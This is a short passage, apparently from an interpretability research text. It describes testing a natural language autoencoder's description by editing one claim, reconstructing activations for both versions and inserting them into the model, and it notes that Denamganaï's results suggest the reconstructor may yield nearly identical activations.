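The same approach could test a description from a natural language autoencoder. The experimenter would change one claim, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and insert each into the model. If the model uses what the claim describes, its outputs should differ in the way expected from the change. Denamganaï's results suggest a practical obstacle, because the reconstructor may produce nearly the same activation for both versions.
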